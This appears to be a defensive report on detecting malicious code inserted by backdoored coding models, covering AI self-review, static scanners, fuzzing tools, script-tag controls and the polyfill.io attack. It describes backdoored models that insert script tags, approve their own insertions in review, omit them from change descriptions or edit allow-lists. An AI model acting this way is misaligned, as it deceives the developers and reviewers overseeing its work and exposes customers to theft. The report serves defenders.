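An AI reviewer can read a long change within minutes of its submission, so it is an obvious way to shorten the review queue. According to GitHub figures cited in Osmani's *Agentic Code Review*, Copilot has done more than 60 million reviews, and an agent takes part in over a fifth of all reviews on the platform. In the Harvard data, 79.1% of firms had adopted AI review tools, though people still did most of the reviewing.

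Humans can be less involved elsewhere. Rahman and colleagues cite a study in which many AI-written pull requests received no review. Automated agents did a substantial part of the reviews that did take place, and the people involved were often directing the agent rather than examining the code themselves.

Copilot's review feature did badly in an early test. In *GitHub's Copilot Code Review*, Amro and Alalfi (2025) submitted seven collections of deliberately vulnerable programs as pull requests in early 2025, when the feature was in public preview. The collections contained hundreds of documented vulnerabilities, but Copilot made fewer than 20 comments in total, mostly about spelling and minor style issues. It reviewed 1,011 files of WebGoat, a program built to teach people about web vulnerabilities, and commented only on one typing error.

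The size of the pull requests may explain some of this, since no team would normally submit a thousand files at once. But Copilot also missed database injection and cross-site scripting in test cases of nine files each. It was also inconsistent, making no comments in its first review of one web program and seven in its second, a few of which mentioned passwords and unsafe input. It skipped file types it did not support, including the build file that lists an Android app's dependencies.

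Those results are nearly two years old and a poor guide to current tools. In an October 2026 test reported in *CyberDual* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), three reviewing agents removed 85% to 91% of 1,088 planted flaws. One vendor's reviewer caught about two thirds of the flaws that another vendor's reviewer missed.

This is far above the 54% that people achieved in the 2022 experiment when told to look for security problems, although the flaws and the code were too different for a direct comparison. The planted flaws were all memory errors in C and C++ libraries, and the agents were told to look for such errors. So the test can't show whether an AI reviewer would question an unfamiliar script address or package name, which needn't involve a programming error.

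### When a model reviews its own code

In the LeadDev survey, 47% of respondents said their organizations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. This has some value if the model is uncorrupted, since the agents Sun and colleagues tested could usually recognize their own flaws when asked. Ronacher argues that if machines write the code, machines must also review it, so that people see only changes that have already survived severe criticism.

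Having a model review its own code fails against a backdoor in the model, because the same weights produce both the insertion and the review. An attacker who trains a model to add a script tag in certain projects can also train it to approve that tag when it reviews them. If the project itself is the trigger, as with AISLE's models, the trigger is also present during review, because the reviewer reads the same files. Opening a new session or telling the model to act as a strict security expert changes the prompt but not the weights.

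Training a model to insert malicious code doesn't necessarily train it to overlook that code in review, and an attacker might not add that training. Some backdoored models might therefore describe their own script tag accurately when asked, so self-review could expose a carelessly made backdoor. But the model's approval is very weak evidence that the code is safe, because the team can't tell whether the model found no problem or was trained not to report one.

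Having a person check what the AI reviewer flags doesn't solve this problem, because a corrupted reviewer would not flag the insertion. In the LeadDev survey, 74% said that a person always or usually does this check, which is a good way to weed out false alarms but not to find code the reviewer deliberately passed over.

The risk is greater when people read only the changes that look dangerous. Kerner quotes Harjot Gill, CodeRabbit's chief executive, as saying that most of the company's own low-risk changes ship without human review. Gill recommends having an engineer who owns the area review any changes to payments, permissions, database structure and shared interfaces. An extra script on a sign-up page or a new package name might fit none of those categories, yet either could expose customers' passwords.

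### What independence would require

Paul Nashawaty, an analyst quoted in the same article, would not let the agent that wrote the code be its final validator. But choosing a different agent may not be enough, because two products can run on the same model under different names. A team that wants an independent reviewer has to find out which model weights each tool uses and where they came from.

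Two sets of weights can also share a backdoor if one derives from the other. Companies often adapt an open-weight model by fine-tuning it, which means adjusting its existing weights by training it further on their own examples. If none of those examples contains the trigger, the training doesn't directly correct the hidden behavior. The behavior may fade anyway, but the company can't count on it. A company might fine-tune one copy of a backdoored model to write code and another to review it. Both copies could still carry the backdoor, even though their names and checksums would differ.

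Models built from different base models may still have learned from the same poisoned data, because poisoning takes few documents and developers collect much of their training text from the same public websites. But an attacker would have to get the backdoor into both the model that writes the code and the model that reviews it, and make the second approve what the first inserts, which is considerably harder than corrupting a single model.

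Even uncorrupted models from different companies miss some of the same flaws. In Yang and colleagues' test, the second vendor's reviewer caught 91% of the planted flaws overall, but only about two thirds of those that the first vendor's reviewer had missed. A second vendor is still worth having, but a team shouldn't assume that the two reviewers' errors are unrelated.

The reviewer's independence also depends on what it receives. A coding model often writes the description of its own change, and that description may omit malicious code or give a plausible reason for it. The reviewer should therefore work from the developer's original request and the complete diff, and check which part of the request each addition serves. The model that wrote the code also shouldn't be able to edit the reviewer's instructions or merge its own change.

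Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners, who were more willing to review an AI-written change if it had a limited scope, a clear rationale, evidence of testing and a person accountable for it. These conditions make sense for ordinary work, but a backdoored model can supply a convincing rationale and passing tests. A limited scope is more useful against malicious code, because an unrelated line stands out more in a small change.

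A human reviewer shares no weights with the model that wrote the code. Many projects already require human involvement for other reasons. Rahman and colleagues cite a count of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub projects, in which 118 had a policy on AI contributions and 74% of those policies required it. But if the person reads the same model's summary instead of the diff, the review again depends on the model it is supposed to check.

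## What can static analysis see, and how much does it find?

A conventional scanner shares no weights with the model that wrote the code, and it applies the same checks to every change, however many it scans. But it can catch a malicious insertion only if someone has already written a rule that matches it.

### Matching patterns and following data

Three lines of Python are enough to create a database injection flaw:

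```
name = request.args["name"]
query = "SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
db.execute(query)
```

The first line takes a name that a visitor typed into a web page. The second pastes it into a database command, and the third runs the command.

A scanner first parses the program, turning its text into a tree of parts. The tree represents the third line as a call to a function named `execute` with one argument. This lets the scanner ignore spacing and line breaks, and distinguish a real call from the same word in a comment.

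The simpler technique is pattern matching. Someone writes a rule describing a shape in the tree, and the scanner reports every place where that shape occurs. A rule for injection might match any call to `execute` whose argument is text joined to something else with a plus sign. It would catch the example if the programmer had put everything on one line, but it misses the code as written because the argument on the third line is just the variable `query`. A broader rule could flag any text that starts with SELECT and is joined to a variable. That would catch the second line, but also harmless code, such as a command joined to a table name that the programmer chose.

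The other technique, data-flow or taint analysis, follows values through the program. Its rules list sources, where untrusted data enters, and sinks, which are dangerous operations. They also list sanitizers, which are operations that make data safe. In the example, the scanner works through these steps:

1. `request.args` is a source, so the scanner marks `name` as tainted.
2. Joining tainted text to other text produces tainted text, so `query` is tainted too.
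3. `db.execute` is a sink and its argument is tainted, so the scanner reports a flaw.

The usual repair is to put a placeholder in the command and pass the name separately:

```
db.execute("SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = ?", [name])
```

The database now treats the name only as data. The command contains nothing from the visitor, so the scanner reports nothing. It also wouldn't flag the table name that matched the broad pattern, because that value doesn't come from a source.

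*Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues, 2026) describes the same path from poorly checked input to a sensitive operation in several other common web flaws, including cross-site scripting. One technique can therefore find many kinds of flaw. Tracing the path gets harder as programs grow, because a value may pass through functions in many files, or the program may store it and read it back later. Following every possible route would take too long, so scanners use shortcuts that cause both missed flaws and false alarms.

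### Why the rule has to come first

Both techniques need a person to decide in advance what is dangerous. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (Hermann, Peldszus and Berger, 2026) surveyed 246 static security analyzers from research published up to the end of 2024. Together, the tools can detect 161 of the more than 900 weakness types in the CWE catalog. Some of the others concern hardware or design, which a source-code scanner can't be expected to check. Any single tool covers far fewer than 161, and most concentrate on a small set of well-known flaws such as injection and memory errors.

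Some mistakes are hard to describe in a general rule. *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (Tang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) gives an example from BlueZ, the Bluetooth software for Linux, which accepted connections from devices that had never been paired with the computer. The fix added a pairing check. The researchers inspected two CodeQL rules about authentication, and neither covered a missing check of this kind. Accepting a connection is normal for Bluetooth software, so a scanner would need a rule about BlueZ's own policy to report the flaw.

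A static analysis rule can miss the kind of flaw it was written to find. In Nagios, a program that monitors computer networks, certain requests made one function pass a null pointer (one that points to no valid memory) to another function, which used it without checking. Tang and colleagues ran two CodeQL rules for null pointers on the original functions. Both rules worked on simple test examples, but neither reported the real flaw. By default, CodeQL treats pointers as valid, and its analysis did not track the null value from one function to the other.

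Deliberate backdoors raise the same difficulty. In 2021, an attacker added a short piece of code to PHP, the programming language behind many websites, and described the change as a typo fix. If a request header contained a certain word, the server would run whatever code followed that word. Ganz, Ashraf and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Backdoors in Collaboration Graphs of Software Repositories*, argue that no static analyzer would flag this code as insecure without knowing the context. That may be too pessimistic, since untrusted input reaches an operation that runs code. But a taint rule would catch it only if someone had listed PHP's internal functions for reading headers as sources and those for running code as sinks.

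BadSeek's rule that identifies administrators by their email domain is even harder to detect. The rule is plainly visible in the code, and many companies have one like it for their own staff. No untrusted value reaches a forbidden operation. A team could write a scanner rule that flags every email domain in its sign-in code, but the team would have to anticipate that danger.

### A test on 20,000 C and C++ cases

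Tang and colleagues tested three widely used scanners, running one version of Semgrep and releases of CodeQL and Infer from 2021, 2024 and 2026. Semgrep mostly matches patterns, though some of its rules follow data within a file. CodeQL turns a program into a database and runs queries on it, including some about data flow. Infer summarizes what each function does and uses the summaries to find errors such as misused memory.

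The 20,000 cases are snapshots of C and C++ code from 1,116 open-source projects, dated 2016 to 2025. Half are vulnerable versions, usually from just before a security fix, and half are fixed versions. The researchers counted a snapshot as flagged if the scanner raised at least one qualifying alert in the examined files, normally those that a change had touched.

| Scanner | Vulnerable snapshots flagged | Repaired snapshots flagged | AUROC |
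|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL 2021 | 7.1% | 7.5% | 0.498 |
| CodeQL 2024 | 13.1% | 13.0% | 0.501 |
| CodeQL 2026 | 20.7% | 21.3% | 0.497 |
| Infer 2021 | 3.6% | 3.7% | 0.499 |
| Infer 2024 | 10.2% | 5.1% | 0.526 |
| Infer 2026 | 8.5% | 8.9% | 0.498 |
| Semgrep | 46.5% | 47.9% | 0.495 |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen vulnerable snapshot gets more alerts than a randomly chosen repaired one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect scanner 1. The results ranged from 0.495 to 0.526, so the number of alerts was almost useless for telling vulnerable code from repaired code.

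AUROC can make a cautious scanner look worse than it is, however. If each snapshot is simply flagged or not, the formula is:

AUROC = ½ + (share of vulnerable flagged − share of repaired flagged) ÷ 2

The two percentage columns are easier to interpret than AUROC, because a scanner that flagged 20% of the vulnerable snapshots and none of the repaired ones would be very useful but have an AUROC of only 0.6. Infer's 2024 release flagged vulnerable snapshots twice as often as repaired ones, while every other scanner flagged both at nearly the same rate.

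CodeQL's recall on this measure nearly tripled between 2021 and 2026, but its false positives also increased. The 2026 release flagged 1,356 more vulnerable snapshots than the 2021 release, but also 1,376 more repaired snapshots, which are false positives.

### What those alerts were about

The scoring counts any alert in a vulnerable file as a success, even if the alert concerns something else, and any alert in a repaired file as a false alarm, even if it points to a different, real flaw. So the scoring can show whether a scanner's alerts separate vulnerable code from repaired code, but not how many of the known flaws the scanner found.

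One Semgrep rule reports every use of `memset`, a standard function that fills a block of memory, whether or not the memory holds anything sensitive. It produced 63% of Semgrep's alerts and fired in 3,837 vulnerable snapshots and 3,932 repaired ones.

In libxml2, a library written in C, Semgrep reported eight uses of memory after its release. It had apparently applied a C++ rule to a variable named `delete`. In C++, `delete` is the command that releases memory. These reports counted as a success because the snapshot was vulnerable, although the repair was in a different file.

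The researchers checked whether alerts pointed to the actual flaws in the projects where a scanner's score had dropped most sharply between two years. Only 6 of 39 CodeQL alerts and 2 of 620 Infer alerts were on a line that the repair changed. Semgrep flagged nine of the snapshots they examined, but none of its alerts there concerned the repaired flaw.

These shares come from extreme cases and may not hold for the whole collection. An alert can be correct without touching a repaired line, because a dangerous operation and the missing check may be in different places. In 11 of 20 pairs of snapshots that the researchers examined for Semgrep, they had scored different files before and after the repair. The file with the flaw could therefore be missing from the vulnerable side, which would make the flaw impossible for Semgrep to find.

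The study covers recorded vulnerabilities, not sabotage, but a backdoored model that adds one flaw to sound code would similarly leave two nearly identical versions of a file, only one of them flawed. The results suggest that a team would learn little from whether the file has alerts. Checking only the alerts introduced by the change might work better because it would exclude old `memset` warnings, but the study didn't test this.

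### Scans that miss part of the code

A scanner may also report nothing because it didn't fully analyze the code. Every Semgrep run in the study ended with a success message, but in 79% of cases its records show code it couldn't parse or a rule that timed out, and in 109 cases it scanned no files.

Infer must observe a program's build before it can analyze the program, and the build often failed or yielded nothing. With the 2026 release, the first run recorded no source files for 4,120 snapshots that eventually succeeded. The researchers' recovery procedure then produced a valid report, which could be empty. On a team's dashboard, an empty report would look the same as a clean result.

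Requiring a person to closely read the code that the scanner couldn't parse may be more realistic than blocking every change that it didn't fully parse. If Semgrep's rate is typical of C and C++ projects, blocking would stop most changes, and developers would soon look for a way around it.

### Scanning AI-written code

Scanners did better on short Python programs. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, Firouzi and Ghafari (2026) ran CodeQL and Semgrep on 1,080 programs that GPT-4o wrote for 108 tasks, each built around one type of flaw. The model solved each task ten times, criticizing and revising its own code along the way. One reviewer checked every program for the flaw in question, and a second reviewer checked a tenth of them and nearly always agreed. They judged 39% of the programs vulnerable.

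The table includes precision, the share of flagged programs that are vulnerable. The last column is calculated from the paper's other figures.

| Scanner | Recall | Precision | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 34% | 67% | about 11% |
| Semgrep | 54% | 52% | about 32% |
| Flagged by both | 30% | 76% | about 6% |

CodeQL found about 143 of the roughly 421 vulnerable programs. Its precision was 67%, so it must have flagged about 214 programs, including about 71 of the 659 secure ones. CodeQL agreed with the reviewers on 61% of programs and Semgrep on 65%, according to the paper's text, but the paper's recall and precision figures imply about 68% for CodeQL and 63% for Semgrep.

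Using both scanners and accepting an alert from either would give a recall of 58% (34% + 54% − 30%), only four points more than Semgrep alone, and would raise the false positive rate to about 37%. If the two scanners missed flaws independently, their combined recall would be 70%.

Both scanners clearly separated vulnerable programs from secure ones here, unlike in the C and C++ study. The programs were short and each task targeted a catalogued flaw, which suits scanners. The reviewers also ignored any flaw except the targeted one, so some apparent false alarms may have been correct warnings about other flaws.

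One program that neither scanner flagged was supposed to redirect visitors only to addresses on a permitted domain. It checked the text of the address against a pattern, but an attacker could get past the check by putting the permitted domain before an @ sign and the real destination after it. A rule that only looks for a missing check won't find this flaw, because the program has a check that is slightly wrong.

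### Four known flaws in WordPress plugins

Neef and colleagues ran the free edition of Semgrep on four WordPress plugins, using its public rule sets for PHP, WordPress and general security. Each plugin had one recently disclosed vulnerability that the researchers had confirmed they could exploit. Semgrep found none of the four vulnerabilities. It reported 19 other issues, but the paper doesn't establish how many of those were real. It raised no alerts for the plugin with a database injection flaw.

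Four flaws are too few to estimate a detection rate. A scanner that finds half of all such flaws would miss four in a row one time in 16. These flaws had also remained in published plugins until someone reported them, so they may be harder to find than average. Neef and colleagues note that custom or more advanced rules might have found more.

The six language models in the same study found the known flaw in 35% to 63% of attempts, but all six missed the flaw in one plugin. That plugin escapes a visitor's text, replacing characters that a browser could read as code, and then edits the escaped text in a way that makes it dangerous again. Some models analyzed this code but treated the escaping as sufficient. A taint rule that lists escaping as a sanitizer would also miss the flaw, because the scanner stops tracking a value once it has been escaped.

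### The patterns that suit scanners best

Most of the code planted in Oh and colleagues' experiment with a poisoned assistant is much easier for static analysis to find. The ECB encryption mode and `shell=True`, the option that passes a command through the operating system's shell, both appear in a program by name. The planted database query joins text to a variable, as in the three-line example.

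Common scanners have rules for such patterns. Bandit, a free scanner for Python, warns about commands that use `shell=True` and about database commands built by joining text. It also flags ECB in one popular encryption library. Code for another library may specify ECB differently, so a team should check that its rules cover the libraries it uses. The fourth planted weakness, a fixed encryption key, is harder to describe in a rule because almost any text could be a key. A scanner has to rely on the variable's name or trace the text to the encryption function.

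It is unknown how much of the planted code a scanner would have caught in the participants' programs, but it would have helped with the reasons they gave for letting the code through. A scanner checks for injection even when the developer is short of time, and it can flag ECB for a developer who has never studied encryption. A rule for `shell=True` would also have flagged the program by the security specialist whose filter was incomplete, because the program still used that option.

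An attacker who relies on well-known insecure patterns risks being caught if the team runs a scanner and acts on its alerts. However, researchers have shown that attackers can insert malicious code that scanners miss.

### Rules for malicious code

Some tools look for signs of malice instead of ordinary flaws. Help Net Security's *PRevent* describes two free tools from the security company Apiiro, a scanner for pull requests and a set of rules for Semgrep. Both look for deliberately unreadable code and for code that a program builds and executes at runtime. Apiiro chose these signs because they are common in malicious code and rare in normal projects.

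The company claims this catches nearly all known incidents, but the article gives no detection or false alarm rates. The rules cover 15 programming languages but not C, so they would not have applied to the PHP backdoor, which was in the part of PHP written in C. They also assume the attacker has something to hide in the code itself. BadSeek's administrator rule is plain, readable code that would fit neither description.

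### Looking at who changed what

Ganz and colleagues trained a model on the histories of 90 projects, including who changed which files and functions, when, and how they described the change. The model ignores most of what the code does and flags commits (saved changes) that don't fit a project's usual pattern. The attacker behind the PHP backdoor made the change at about 6 a.m. while impersonating a project maintainer whose previous 20 commits had all come after 6 p.m.

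The researchers tested the method on 19 projects with real backdoors, and it detected the backdoor in 15 (78.9%). That rate depends heavily on 11 small projects infected by the same worm, all of which the method caught. Six of those 11 had only one commit, so there was no harmless commit to flag by mistake. In the other eight projects, which included PHP, the method found four backdoors and missed four.

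The paper gives a false alarm rate of 0.7% when every commit counts equally, but its project-by-project rates, weighted the same way, average about 2.3%. If every project counts equally, the average is 10.75%, because the method flagged at least half of the harmless commits in three of the smallest projects.

The missed backdoors are especially relevant to coding models because maintainers planted them in their own projects. For two of the projects, Ganz and colleagues explain that the model therefore had little basis for flagging the author. The other two projects were the packages colors.js and node-ipc.

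A backdoored assistant creates the same problem without a dishonest maintainer. A trusted developer asks for a feature, accepts the code and commits it under their own name at their usual time of day. The change affects files they often work on, and its description is accurate except that it omits the inserted code. None of the signs the method uses to flag a suspicious author are present.

The remaining signal is a mismatch between a commit's description and its code, which the method detected least well. In tests with artificial anomalies, its accuracy was 65% on commits whose descriptions came from a different change. A single extra line in an otherwise accurate change would probably be harder to notice than a completely wrong description. An unusual file could still reveal the insertion. The method found one of the real backdoors because the attacker had edited the list of packages the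 project depends on.

### Running the program to expose a backdoor

*Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, October 2026) presents Lily, a tool that doesn't depend on who wrote a change. Lily runs the program, so it isn't purely static. It uses fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of automatically generated inputs, and records the system calls that each input causes. System calls are requests a program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file or start another program.

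For each change, Lily fuzzes the new version for ten minutes. It raises an alarm only if an input meets two conditions:

- The input causes a combination of system calls that the new version never makes on a collection of ordinary test inputs.
- The old version doesn't make the same combination of calls when it receives the same input.

One example is a real backdoor in vsFTPd, a file-transfer server, which let anyone who logged in with a username containing a smiley face take control of the machine. When the fuzzer generates such a username, the infected release opens a network connection and starts a command shell, which the previous release doesn't do. Lily then traces the unusual calls back to the changed code. The two releases differed by 1,407 lines in five files, and Lily's report narrowed this down to seven lines.

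Lily was tested on 13 backdoors, three from real attacks and ten made by researchers for testing. It caught them in 90% of runs when it checked a single commit and in 83% when it checked a whole release. On harmless changes, it raised false alarms in 0.2% of runs for commits and 4.3% for releases. It needs both conditions, because either one alone would have raised false alarms in at least 10% of runs on harmless commits.

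A false alarm rate of 0.2% is low enough to make rare attacks worth looking for. If one commit in 1,000 contained a backdoor of the kind tested, Lily would raise about two false alarms and have a 90% chance of catching the backdoor, so roughly one alarm in three would be genuine.

Kokkonis and colleagues also claim that Lily could have prevented three real attacks, including the one on PHP. Lily detected the PHP backdoor in 16 of 20 ten-minute runs, so a single run could have missed it. The researchers could not compare Lily directly with Ganz and colleagues' older tool because they could not run that tool on a modern system.

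Lily can find a backdoor only if the fuzzer reaches it. This requires a harness, a small program that passes the fuzzer's inputs to the code under test. Across 337 commits that changed code, the fuzzer reached only about 32% of the relevant lines on average, mostly because the harnesses were incomplete. The researchers found that harnesses had improved over time and modern ones reach nearly all of the code in such commits.

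Most of the backdoors in the test did something drastic, such as running an attacker's commands or deleting the user's files. Malicious code inserted by a coding model may be much less conspicuous. Lily would probably miss an added script tag, because the server sends the altered page with the same system calls as before and the harmful program runs in the visitor's browser. It could also miss an inserted database injection flaw, since the operating system may handle the attacker's query like any other.

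## Would an added script source be caught?

Suppose a developer asks a coding model to add a phone number field to a shop's sign-up page. A backdoored model could return the following diff, in which a plus sign marks each added line:

```
 <head>
   <title>Create an account</title>
+  <link rel="stylesheet" href="/css/phone-field.css">
+  <script async src="https://stats.example.net/v2/page.js"></script>
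 </head>
 <form action="/signup" method="post">
   <input name="email" type="email">
+  <label for="phone">Phone number</label>
+  <input id="phone" name="phone" type="tel">
```

The phone field works as requested. The script line is harmless here because example.net is a test domain that nobody can register, but in a real attack the attacker would control the address. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* reports that BadSeek's developer needed fewer than 100 examples and 30 minutes on one graphics card to train a model to add such a line.

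### What the line does

The customer's browser runs whatever `page.js` contains, with the same powers as the shop's own scripts. The script can read what the customer types and change the rest of the page, as the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Page Security and Preventing E-Skimming* (2025) explains. The council writes the security rules for businesses that take card payments.

The server's owner can also replace the script after the review. Salesforce's *Load JavaScript Files from Third-Party Endpoints* forbids developers from loading scripts from outside servers because the code could change without a new version number, and neither the customer's administrator nor Salesforce's security reviewers would know.

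### What a reviewer sees

Lines like this are common. The Web Almanac, a regular survey of millions of web pages, found at least one outside tracker, such as an advertising or visitor-statistics service, on 75% of them. Sites also load fonts and videos from other companies' servers. An attacker can choose a domain name that fits in with these. One 2024 attack used googie-anaiytics.com, which a skimming reviewer could easily read as Google Analytics.

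The review experiments give no detection rate for a line like this. However, a reviewer who compares the diff with the request could notice that a phone number field doesn't need a script from another company.

Opening the script's address is a weaker check than it seems, because the server can detect the type of device requesting the file. It can send a clean file to an office computer and a different one to a customer's phone, so a reviewer could carefully read the whole file and still not see the code that customers will run.

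### What scanners look for

A scanner can easily find script tags with outside addresses, but it needs a rule for deciding which to report. One common rule reports tags that lack an integrity hash, a checksum the browser uses to verify the file. SonarSource's *HTML static code analysis* includes this rule as a "security hotspot", meaning code that a person should review rather than a definite flaw.

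Fluid Attacks' *Html Missing Subresource Integrity* describes a similar rule, which reports any tag that loads a script or style sheet from outside the site without a hash. The result doesn't depend on who owns the address, so a legitimate analytics tag without a hash gets the same warning as the attacker's tag. The attacker can avoid the warning by including a hash.

CodeQL's rule is narrower. According to GitHub's *Inclusion of functionality from an untrusted source*, it checks for scripts loaded over an unencrypted connection and for scripts loaded from certain listed hosts without a hash. The example uses an encrypted connection and an unlisted host, so this rule would miss it. SonarSource also has a rule against full web addresses in pages, which would presumably flag the example, but also ordinary links to other sites.

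Fixing a missing-hash warning can make a malicious tag look safer. ZAP, a free tool that tests running websites, calculates a hash from the file the outside server sent and prints it beside the warning. A developer who pastes that hash into the tag removes the warning without anyone having read the file. SonarSource advises comparing the hash with one from a different source, but an attacker's script has no trustworthy second source.

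### Subresource Integrity

The browser feature that uses these hashes is called Subresource Integrity (SRI). A protected tag looks like this:

```
<script src="https://stats.example.net/v2/page.js"
        integrity="sha384-[hash of the approved file]"
        crossorigin="anonymous"></script>
```

The browser calculates the hash of the file it receives and runs the file only if that hash matches the expected one. The *Subresource Integrity* specification explains that an encrypted connection doesn't give this protection, because it authenticates the server and not the content.

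SRI stops the server's owner from replacing the file later, so if a reviewer has read the file and found it harmless, customers will get that same file. But a backdoored model that writes the tag also supplies the hash, which it can learn in training along with the address. The browser then only confirms that the file is the one the attacker chose. That file can also fetch a second program that has no hash, so a reviewer who reads the file also has to check what else it loads.

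The model could also leave the hash out, since browsers normally run scripts without one. Helme describes a newer setting, Integrity-Policy, that lets a site require hashes. It would block the line in the example, but not a version with the attacker's own hash.

The Web Almanac's *Security* chapter (2025) found SRI on 25.9% of desktop pages and 23.6% of mobile pages in a July 2025 crawl. About three quarters of pages use no hashes at all, so a rule that flags missing hashes would raise many alerts about ordinary tags.

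### Content Security Policy

A Content Security Policy (CSP) is a set of rules that a site sends to the browser along with a page. It can list the places that scripts may come from:

```
Content-Security-Policy: script-src 'self' https://www.googletagmanager.com
```

With this policy, the browser runs scripts from the shop itself and from Google's tag manager, and blocks the one from `stats.example.net`. It blocks that script even if everyone who checked the diff missed the line. The phone field still works, so nobody has a reason to add the blocked address to the allowed list.

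Few sites have a policy that would do this. The Web Almanac found a CSP on 21.9% of sites, but most policies serve other purposes, such as making the browser use encrypted connections. The six most common policy texts account for 59% of policies on desktop and 66% on mobile, and none of them limits where scripts can come from. If sites follow the same pattern, at most about 9% have a policy that could block the example. Report URI's *10 Years of Web Security* (2026) reports 170,057 policies in a June 2026 crawl of 819,002 top sites, or about 21%. These newer data don't suggest that many more sites have any policy.

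Some policies that restrict scripts are too loose to help. A policy might allow any HTTPS address, or a public host where anyone can upload a file. About a fifth of sites with script rules use a nonce, a random value that the server creates for each page view and puts in both the policy and the approved tags. A coding model that imitates existing script tags could copy the nonce's placeholder too, and the browser would then accept the new tag whatever address it loads from.

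The Web Almanac also found that 92% of sites with script rules use a keyword that usually allows code written directly into the page. The keyword doesn't allow scripts from unlisted addresses, but an attacker could use it to put the harmful program in the page itself. The program would then be in the diff, where reviewers and scanners could examine it.

A coding agent may also be able to change the policy. Many projects keep it in their own settings, where the agent can add the attacker's address in the same diff as the script tag. The reviewer then has a second line to notice, in a file that probably changes rarely. A team can make such a change harder by keeping the policy outside the project or requiring a named person to approve edits to it.

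### The polyfill.io attack

In 2024, polyfill.io, a script source that site owners had chosen themselves, began serving malicious code on more than 100,000 websites. It supplied small programs that give older browsers the features of newer ones, and a site could add it with one short line of code. Willison (2024) writes in *25th June 2024* that the service began at the Financial Times.

A Chinese company, Funnull, took over the polyfill.io domain and the project's GitHub account in February 2024. Cloudflare, which carries web traffic for many sites, warned that every site loading the script from that domain now relied on the new owner. The service's original creator told sites to remove the script immediately. On June 25, Sansec's *Polyfill supply chain attack hits 100K+ sites* (2024) reported that the domain was sending malware to mobile users. Sites using the script included the academic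 library JSTOR and the World Economic Forum.

The program that Sansec decoded sent people to a sports betting site. It did nothing on Windows or Mac computers, or for visitors whose cookies marked them as administrators, so a site's own staff were among the people least likely to see the attack. Phone users who arrived from another website were always potential targets. In the printed code, most others had a 10% to 20% chance of being potential targets, depending on the hour. The program also waited two seconds if it found a visitor-statistics service on the page, presumably to stay out of the statistics.

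SecurityWeek reports that the problem came to light when site owners complained of strange behavior, and that two security companies, Sansec and C/side, then confirmed the cause. Sansec says someone quickly removed complaints from the project's GitHub page. Within days of the report, Cloudflare was automatically replacing the script on sites it served, and the domain's registrar had suspended the domain.

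Scanner rules for the Polyfill attack came after it was discovered. Semgrep's *Protect your code from the Polyfill supply chain attack* (2024) offered one on June 26. GitHub's *CodeQL 2.18.1 (2024-07-25)* (2024) added a rule for untrusted domains a month after the exposure. Its list includes polyfill.io, and teams can add other domains. Such rules can find known bad domains in old code, but not one an attacker has just registered.

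In Dave's thread *Detecting Polyfill.io CDN references*, a SonarQube user asked for a way to block listed hosts, and staff recommended the missing-hash rule. But hashes were a poor fit for polyfill.io because it sent different code to different browsers. According to GitHub's documentation, a tag can list several acceptable hashes, but someone would have to keep that list up to date.

The sites had added polyfill.io before it turned malicious, so the case doesn't show whether reviewers would catch a malicious address when it first appears in a diff. It does show how an attack can be discovered after the code has shipped, since polyfill.io visibly redirected visitors on a huge number of sites. A coding model's insertion would probably be harder to notice at that stage, because a script that quietly copies passwords from one shop shows customers no sign of the theft. The PCI Security Standards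 Council warns that silent theft of card details can go undetected for long periods. The polyfill.io attackers may also have gone unexposed for a year, because Sansec says they had used other domains to spread malware since at least June 2023.

### The rule for payment pages

Businesses that handle card payments already have to account for their scripts. The current card security standard, PCI DSS 4.0.1, has a requirement numbered 6.4.3 that covers every script running in the customer's browser on a payment page. WithPCI's *Requirement 6.4.3* reproduces the wording, which has three parts:

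- The business has a method to confirm that each script is authorized.
- It has a method to assure each script's integrity.
- It keeps an inventory of all scripts, with a written reason why each is necessary.

A companion requirement, 11.6.1, covers monitoring the page for tampering. Both took full effect on April 1, 2025, according to Jscrambler's *PCI DSS Requirement 6.4.3*.

This approach suits malicious script tags better than searching for flaws does. Nobody has to prove that `stats.example.net` is dangerous, because the script isn't allowed on the page until someone explains why it is needed. But the requirement applies to payment pages, so it might not cover a separate sign-up page, where a script could steal passwords. It also lets the business choose how to authorize scripts. If a developer lets the assistant maintain the inventory, a backdoored model can add its own script and give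 "visitor statistics" as the reason.

### An alert for every new address

A team can apply the same principle to all its pages with a simple automatic check. The check collects the outside hosts named in the changed code and removes those that the team has already approved:

new hosts = hosts in the changed code − approved hosts

If any host remains, the change waits until a person decides. In the example, `stats.example.net` remains. The table compares this alert with two kinds of scanner rule.

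| Script tag | Missing-hash rule | List of known bad domains | Alert for new addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved analytics tag without a hash | Alert | No alert | No alert |
| Attacker's new tag without a hash | Alert | No alert | Alert |
| Attacker's new tag with a hash | No alert | No alert | Alert |
| polyfill.io tag approved before the sale | Alert | Alert once listed | No alert |

The alert for new addresses would probably improve the odds of catching an added script source more than any of the other controls. It points to the exact line, unlike the general warning that Braz and colleagues gave their reviewers. The reviewer then has to find out who asked for the script and who controls the server. An unknown address that nobody asked for would be strong grounds for investigating the model. None of the studies of review or scanning measured such an alert, so this judgment is based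 on how the controls work.

The number of alerts should be manageable if a team rarely adds outside services. Suppose 1,000 changes include nine legitimate new addresses and one malicious one. The person gets ten alerts, one of them real, whereas the reviewer in the earlier example, with a 10% false positive rate, flagged about 100 harmless changes.

A program can also assemble a script's address from fragments while it runs, so a search of the code may not find it. Opening the finished page in a test browser and recording which servers it contacts would catch some of these scripts. A CSP made from the same approved list would block others in the customer's browser.

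An approved host can later start serving malicious code, as polyfill.io did. GitLab's *Inclusion of Functionality from Untrusted Control Sphere* recommends hosting outside scripts on the site's own domain where possible. The whole script then appears in the diff, and replacing it takes another change that the team can review.

The person who handles the alert should look up the address instead of relying on the coding model's explanation. The approved list also has to be somewhere the model can't edit, or the model could add its own address before the check runs.

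## Would a substituted dependency be caught?

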